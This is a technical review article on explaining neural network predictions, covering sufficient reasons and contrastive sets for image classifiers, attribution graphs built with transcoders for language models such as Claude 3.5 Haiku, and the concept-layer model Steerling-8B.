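The evidence for contrastive sets is stronger, because erasing a set and seeing the prediction change proves that the set can change it. Canizales and colleagues also prove that the simple test defines the same minimal contrastive sets as the full definition, even if the head isn't monotonic. However, their procedure for shrinking a set removes one word at a time, so it can miss a smaller set. Suppose that erasing "sea", "boat" and "harbour" together changes a prediction, as does erasing "sea" alone, but erasing any two of the three does not. Starting from all three,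 the procedure cannot drop any word from the set, so it wrongly classifies the set as minimal.

### Searching by hitting sets

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved the duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive sets and used it to list all the reasons for a prediction without trying every possible set. Each candidate reason is a minimal hitting set, which includes at least one member of every contrastive set found so far. Canizales and colleagues adapted the search to erased words. On the original lion photograph, without stripes, it works like this:

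1. There are no contrastive sets yet, so the first candidate reason is the empty set. Erasing all four concepts gives a margin of −0.5, so the candidate fails, and erasing the four together can change the prediction.
2. The search shrinks this set. Restoring the mane, fur or grass brings back "lion", so all three must stay in the set. Restoring the stripes makes no difference, so they can go. The contrastive set is {mane, fur, grass}.
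3. Every sufficient reason must include one of these three. The candidate {mane} gives a margin of 3.1, so it is a reason.
4. The next candidates must not contain {mane}. Both {fur} and {grass} pass.
5. No candidates remain, so the search has found all three reasons and the only contrastive set.

The search rarely finishes when there are hundreds of words, so Canizales and colleagues stopped it after 250 rounds. They also ran two other searches. One checked every set of one or two words, and the other tried the reasons found for some pictures on the others in the same group.

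With Ortho or SpLiCE, the hitting-set search took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 pictures. With LEACE, it often exceeded the ten-hour limit because LEACE has to calculate a new transformation for every combination of words. The search with LEACE found contrastive sets but almost no sufficient reasons, because testing a short reason requires erasing nearly the whole vocabulary.

### Thousands of reasons for one picture

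The researchers studied CLIP, which assigns each picture to the class whose text vector is most similar, and ResNet18 and VGG19 networks whose final layers they had retrained. The pictures came from RIVAL10, which has ten classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT, which has satellite images of ten types of land. They examined 12 groups of pictures, each containing either correct predictions for one class or one kind of mistake.

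A single picture can have thousands of reasons. With Ortho, the third search found an average of 548 sufficient reasons and 1,602 contrastive sets per picture for cars that ResNet18 classified correctly. For lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture, it found 10,234 sufficient reasons per picture.

Many pictures shared the same reasons. In most groups, ten or fewer sets of concepts were enough to give every picture at least one valid explanation. When the researchers split a group in half at random, the two halves usually shared some of their five most common sets. A user could therefore read a short list for the whole group, though it gives only one of many possible explanations for each picture.

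Sets of one or two words applied to more pictures than longer sets did. However, this comparison favours short sets, because the researchers searched exhaustively only for sets of up to two words and so could more easily miss longer ones.

The erasure method had a large effect on the results. These are the most common sets for the cars that ResNet18 classified correctly, where a minus sign marks a word with negative strength:

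| Method | Sufficient reason | Share of pictures | Contrastive set | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortho | flight (−) | 88% | drive, flight (−), animal (−), wild (−), hunter (−), farm (−) | 19% |
| SpLiCE | wagon, continental, golf, civic | 17% | civic | 47% |
| LEACE | – | – | wheel, barrier (−) | 89% |

"Civic", "golf" and "continental" probably appear because they are also car names. With Ortho, keeping one word can be enough to preserve the prediction, but changing the prediction may require erasing six. With SpLiCE, erasing "civic" alone often changes the prediction, so every sufficient reason for those pictures must include "civic". The network and the pictures are the same for both methods, so the length of a reason depends on the erasure method as well as the network.

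The Ortho results also contain direct evidence that the head isn't monotonic. The word "taxi" was a sufficient reason by itself for 86% of the car pictures, and the six-word contrastive set, which doesn't include "taxi", applied to 19%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some pictures must have both. In those pictures, the prediction is preserved when only "taxi" is kept but changes when most of the vocabulary is kept with it.

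### Do the reasons describe the network?

Canizales and colleagues kept only pictures for which the full vocabulary counted as an explanation with every erasure method they used on that network. The prediction therefore had to stay the same when each method retained every word. This is a reasonable requirement for a search, but it removes pictures that the vocabulary and the erasure methods handle badly. Any claim that ten sets cover all the pictures applies only to those that passed this filter.

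Some common reasons make little sense. For satellite pictures of annual crops, {fairy} and {coal} were among CLIP's five most common explanations. {modest} alone was enough for VGG19 to classify 96% of its annual-crop pictures correctly, and {memorial} alone was enough for 90%. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Pro judge which words were relevant to each class, and many explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant words. They suggest that these explanations can reveal when a network relies on the wrong things.

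An odd word could also be a product of the method. For VGG19, Canizales and colleagues suspect the linear maps, which compress 4,096 activations into CLIP's 512 dimensions and expand them again. That is less likely for {fairy}, because the classifier was CLIP itself, whose activations already lie in the same space as the concept vectors. Perhaps erasing the other 149 words left so little evidence for any class that a small contribution from "fairy" decided the outcome, much as grass did for the lion with a margin of 0.2. If so, the word would explain little about how CLIP classified the original picture.

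The researchers checked the maps with detectors trained on the vision network's own activations. In one test, erasing "wheels" in CLIP's space and mapping the result back lowered the detector's score for wheels only from 0.92 to 0.79. Erasing "ears" instead lowered the same score to 0.84, a drop more than half as large. In VGG19, mapping the activations to CLIP and back without erasing anything raised the score for wings from 0.003 to 0.33. The researchers consider the checks successful for CLIP and ResNet18, since erasure lowered the right scores, but a concept with a strength of zero in CLIP's space can clearly remain active in the network.

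They also tried removing concepts from the pictures themselves. For example, erasing "sea" and "freight" from the activations changed the prediction for some ships, so they used an image generator to replace the sea and the cargo with a white background. They similarly edited pictures of deer, cars and frogs. The networks still predicted the original class for 96% of the edited pictures, and the erased words still had positive strength in the activations.

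Canizales and colleagues conclude that the networks may infer concepts from context, such as the sea from a ship when no sea is visible. Alternatively, the "sea" direction may partly represent ships. Either way, the contrastive set {sea, freight} describes the effect of editing the network's activations. It doesn't show that the network would have predicted something else if the ship had been photographed without sea or cargo.

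### Formulas over the objects in a picture

In *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) remove concepts from the picture instead of from the activations. They use photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects or their parts. To test a set of objects, they blur everything else and run the picture through the network. The set is sufficient if the class keeps at least 95% of its original score.

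The search starts from a completely blurred picture and adds one object at a time. At each step, it keeps the three most promising sets that are not yet sufficient and extends them. Finally, it removes any set that contains a smaller sufficient one. Most of the resulting reasons had about three objects.

The reasons for a prediction about a picture can be written as a formula such as "bed, or wall and sofa". The formula includes only objects that are present, so a lack of stripes could not appear in it as a reason. Vasu and colleagues also assume that revealing more objects generally raises the score, much like the monotonicity assumption for erased words. If it doesn't, the search can miss reasons, although every set it returns has passed the 95% test.

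This approach avoids the problems with concept vectors and linear maps, because a person decided which pixels show a bed. It also works without access to the network's activations. But it needs outlines for every picture, and heavily blurred pictures are unlike those the network was trained on. The threshold applies to only one class's score, so a set of concepts could keep 95% of the "bedroom" score while another class scores higher.

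To explain a whole class, Vasu and colleagues choose the reason that applies to the most pictures, set those pictures aside and repeat. For bedrooms, the most common reasons were:

| Objects left unblurred | Share of bedroom pictures |
|---|---|
| Bed | 26% |
| Wall and bed | 25% |
| Wall and background | 7% |
| Wall and sofa | 5% |
| Wall | 4% |
| Wall, floor and bed | 3% |

Although "bed" would make "wall and bed" redundant in ordinary logic, the longer reason is still needed here because the bed alone was not enough in the pictures it explains. A reason from one picture therefore doesn't guarantee the prediction for another picture with the same objects, because the objects may look different or appear in different places.

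Twenty such reasons covered about 85% of new pictures of streets and bedrooms, the two classes for which the researchers plotted coverage. They also combined the reasons for all classes into an ordered list, in which the first reason that matches a picture determines the predicted class. For ten types of scene, this list agreed with a VGG19 on 73.5% of new pictures and with a vision transformer on 75.7%. On a different dataset, using parts of objects instead of whole objects, agreement was only 50.3% and 53.5%. The best result, 75.7%, is a fairer measure of how much of the network's behaviour the list explains than the figure of about 85% that Vasu and colleagues give. They adjusted for the network being only about 90% accurate, but agreement with the network's own predictions needs no adjustment for its mistakes.

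## One prompt at a time in language models: attribution graphs

A language model predicts which token, a word or part of a word, comes next in a text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains a single prediction with an attribution graph, which traces the logit of the predicted token back through features in the network's layers to the words of the prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. An exact sum over concepts in the last layer explains only the final step of a prediction, whereas attribution graphs are also meant to show the steps before it.

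### Replacing neurons with sparse features

Most layers of a language model have two parts. Attention moves information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Both add their results to each position's running vector. Because many MLP neurons respond to several unrelated things, Ameisen and colleagues replace the neurons with the features of a transcoder.

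A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation, but a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. It therefore imitates a step of the computation instead of describing the result. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, each feature reads the running vector x at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D₁,ℓ a₁ + D₂,ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ,ℓ a_ℓ

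Here a_ℓ lists the activations of the features at layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. Training sets the matrices E and D, and JumpReLU replaces every value below a threshold with zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. On average, 235 were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Cross-layer features shorten the paths through an attribution graph because one feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers. For a prompt with an analogy about capital cities, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

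Replacing every MLP's outputs with the transcoder's produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes easy cases. Agreement was much higher in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), where the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original on 98.7% of tokens, but the prompts were different.

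### Making the copy exact on one prompt

A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular prediction. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each transcoder prediction and the true MLP output, and add these differences back as fixed error terms. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and the factors that rescale the running vectors. The local replacement model's logits then match the original's exactly.

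The only non-linear steps left are the features' thresholds. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and the contribution of node s to node t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the total weight of all direct routes between the two. These contributions are the edges of the graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. Error nodes have no inputs, so the graph can't explain where they come from.

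Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, the method takes the edges' absolute values and scales them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output. Because absolute values have no sign, high influence doesn't show whether a feature counts for or against the prediction.

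Suppose a graph has one token, "Dallas", one feature, "Texas", and one output, "Austin". The output gets 80% of its input from the Texas feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets half of its input from the token and half from another error node. The token's influence on the output is then 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4, and the other 60% of the influence starts at error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues call the 0.4 the replacement score. Their completeness score is more lenient because it averages the share of each node's immediate input that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. Here it is (1 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.5)/1.8 = 0.67.

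For a real prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the attribution graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, meaning that 39% of the influence started at error nodes. With per-layer transcoders, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but 63% of the influence started at error nodes.

Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes but reduces the explained behaviour by only 20%. The next table shows the trade-off for a prompt that ends in the unfinished acronym "(IA", which the model completes with "SG". Completeness here counts the removed nodes as errors.

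| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Other pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, still far too many for a reader to take in as an explanation.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised the answer. Lindsey and colleagues computed the attribution graph for this prompt, read examples of text that activated its features, and grouped features with similar roles. They named some groups after what activates them, such as "Texas", and others after the tokens they promote, such as "say Austin".

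In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, which promote "Austin" both directly and through the "say Austin" features. The word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, which promote "Austin" in the same two ways. Dallas also connects directly to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step path through Texas.

The researchers then changed the features' activations in the original model:

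| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

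The California features came from the graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Swapping these features in gave the strongest result, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced "Sacramento". Swaps with places that are not US states also worked, though some needed stronger changes.

In the terms used for image classifiers, the swap shows that changing the state features can change the prediction, so those features contain a contrastive set. But this depends on widening the range of allowed values to include negative activations, which never occur in normal use. To inhibit a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original activation. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero is often not enough to change the output meaningfully, and suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

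The experiments also don't show that the named groups are a sufficient reason for "Austin". Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether their simplified diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams omit features that are necessary but uninteresting. In an addition problem, for example, some features represent only that the text is about mathematics. The diagram for Dallas is short partly because it leaves out such features.

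It was also chosen from among the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Why an exact match is not enough

The local replacement model matches the original on its prompt by construction, however poor the transcoder is. Suppose that part of the original computes

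support for Austin = 4 · (Texas + capital − 1)

or zero if this is negative. Both features must then be present for any support. Suppose the transcoder has learned "3 · Texas" instead. On the prompt, both features are 1, so the original gives 4 and the transcoder gives 3. An error term of 1 makes up the difference.

| Texas | Capital | Original | Local replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
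| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The two give the same result on the prompt but different results if either feature is removed. A small error term doesn't guarantee a correct graph. If the transcoder had learned "4 · Texas", the error would be zero, but the graph would still wrongly imply that "capital" didn't matter.

Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the graph describes the original model's mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are informative about which features affect which others. In a stricter test, they made the same change in both models and compared the results. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further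 layers.

Some of the agreement in such experiments is automatic because, with attention fixed, the edge between two features is computed from the same weights that determine the direct effect of one on the other. An intervention is therefore almost certain to confirm that edge. The informative results are the effects several steps away and, especially, the changes in the model's output.

Cross-layer features can also hide real steps. In the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark activating each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph merged the Copenhagen features into the first layer, so it didn't show this exchange. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph is easier to read but less faithful to the model.

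### Attention and missing features

Because the method fixes attention patterns, it can't explain why the model attended to a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promoted "Sally" as the next word, but not that the model attended to that name because it had followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph links the answer "B" to the letter in the list of options, but not to the fact that option B was 1945.

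One proposed remedy is to score pairs of features, one at each of two positions, by how much they increase attention between those positions. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so this could make already large graphs much larger.

A standard graph also contains only active features, so it has the same problem with inactive features that attributions had with the absence of stripes. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, but familiar names suppress them. If the model makes up an answer about a familiar name, the suppressed features may be key to explaining the mistake, but the graph won't show them. The researchers found such features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works only if someone already suspects what to compare.

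Error nodes can hide the mechanism altogether. When a request for malware had scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the model's refusal.

### Features that split, and labels that miss

Some features are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had more specific features. Other features mix meanings. For example, the researchers grouped one feature with "Michael Jordan", although the word "synergy" activated it more strongly.

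Their solution is to group features by the role they play on the prompt. This is reasonable for explaining one prediction, since a feature for Texan law can still contribute "Texas" to the answer. But people do the grouping by hand, and different features may fill the same role on another prompt. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce the manual work. Ameisen and colleagues had also tried automatic grouping, but found no method that covered all the cases they needed.

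People also add the names afterwards as interpretations, and even a name that looks obvious can be wrong. In two-digit addition, researchers can test a feature on every possible problem. This showed that one feature that seemed to represent sums ending in 5 responded specifically to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. Ameisen and colleagues expect such mistakes to be more common for vaguer concepts, where no complete test exists.

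Lindsey and colleagues partly address this concern by choosing their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust a label to fit the results. The graph could still influence the labels, because researchers sometimes use a feature's connections to decide what it means.

### Sparse features against simple baselines

Another criticism is that sparse features may add little in practice. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers trained on the features of sparse autoencoders with standard classifiers trained directly on a model's activations, using 113 yes-or-no tasks with up to 1,024 training examples each. When the researchers could choose either kind of classifier for each task, they chose sparse features for only 14 tasks, and overall performance was slightly lower than with standard classifiers alone.

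They consider this unsurprising, because a standard classifier needs little help when it has plenty of balanced data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that favourable and unfavourable results can both be correct, since studies differ in their baselines and in how they combine features across a text. In one comparison, the apparent advantage of sparse features shrank when the baseline could also combine information from several tokens.

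The negative result is a good reason not to choose sparse features just because a task requires a classifier. It is weaker evidence about attribution graphs, because a classifier can detect a property that the language model never uses, and features could describe a computation well without improving a classifier.

A more direct challenge comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, who compared transcoders with the neurons they replace. In 13 open-source transcoders, many features were close copies of single neurons, and these copies accounted for about half of all feature activations in late layers. The other features were less stable. When the researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, they counted the features with a close match in the other run:

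| Features in the transcoder | Features with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | about 30% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | about 8% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | about 2% |

For most dictionary sizes tested, more than half of the matching features were copies of neurons. Making the dictionary much larger therefore added few features that would also appear in a second run.

Ameisen and colleagues found neurons worse than transcoders on every measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced this on Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, using only the most active neurons. After they added a learned linear correction, however, the neurons matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, but still reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. This supports Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons can give sparse explanations too.

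Transcoders still have advantages over neurons. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in its top example 75.6% of the time, while neurons almost never did. For the colour red, transcoder features combined several neurons with mixed meanings into cleaner concepts. It is still uncertain how many of these cleaner concepts the original model uses. Preliminary results for two cross-layer transcoders also suggest that their links between distant layers may not reflect the original model's computation.

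### Use since 2025

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced free software for producing graphs on open-weight models. The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes the direct effects between nodes and lets users test a graph by setting features to any value. It needs a trained transcoder, and training one takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on an H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for this training.

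Researchers have since applied the method to other kinds of model. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used it to study how models represent different languages. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used it on a version of Gemma 3 that accepts pictures as well as text, though human experts still derived the final explanation from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) extended it to image generators.

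The errors accumulate in ViT-B/32, an image classifier. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that replacing the model's late MLPs left performance close to the original, but replacing all its MLPs at every position made performance worse. Graphs that cover only the late layers are therefore better supported than graphs that trace a prediction all the way back to the image.

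### Building concepts into a language model

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built concepts into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, instead of looking for them after training. The model generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, filling in several hidden tokens at a time, and has a concept layer just before its linear head.

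The concepts come from Atlas, an automatic system that reduced hundreds of millions of document tags to over 33,000 concepts and labelled the training text with them. To check the names, people saw a concept's most typical words and rated how well different names fitted, from 1 to 5. Atlas's names scored 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less. The test covered only 34 concepts and checked the names against the labelled text, not against what the model had learned.

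The concept layer splits the final activation h into three parts, k + u + ε. The first is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts. The second is a similar sum for about three times as many concepts that the model learns without names, and ε is the residual. Because the head is linear, the logit for a token with weight vector w also splits exactly:

logit = k·w + u·w + ε·w

As in the concept bottlenecks for images, this explains only the last step. The residual ε is defined as h − k − u, so the sum is exact however poor the concepts are, and the head receives the same vector h as it would without the concept layer. The split is informative because training rewards correct concept labels and discourages the model from relying on the residual.

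Madsen and colleagues measure how well this works by adding the absolute sizes of the three terms and calculating the concepts' share of the total. For Steerling-8B it was 87.6%. This figure includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much the named ones alone contribute. Opposing terms can also inflate it. If the named concepts contributed +10, the unnamed ones −9 and the residual +1, the concept share would be 95%, yet the residual would supply half of the final logit of 2.

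Removing the residual would raise the share to 100%, but doing so in smaller trial models reduced capability so much that Madsen and colleagues kept the residual. The accuracy figures for Steerling-8B therefore don't show how well it would perform using its concepts alone.

With the residual, the model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That is a good result for a model with such constraints, but it doesn't show how much the concept layer lowers performance, because the models also differ in their training data and design.

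A fairer comparison used smaller models trained with and without the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer worsens performance by the same small amount at every scale, but their fitted curves are too uncertain to estimate this amount for an 8-billion-parameter model. For models of Steerling's type, the estimated lowest achievable loss was 1.94 with concepts and 2.66 without, but the error ranges overlap, so the difference doesn't establish that concepts help. The smallest models also distort the curves, because at 10 million parameters the concept layer makes up about 89% of the model.

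Madsen and colleagues also tested whether they could steer the model by adding a concept's vector to its activations. After the main training run, steering brought out the intended concept more strongly than asking for it in the prompt, with a score of 1.07 against 0.91 out of 2. But the quality of the text was much lower, at 0.97 against 1.59. About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the researchers added their vectors. They attribute both problems to the model never having encountered such changes during training, and they added a steering phase to the next stage.
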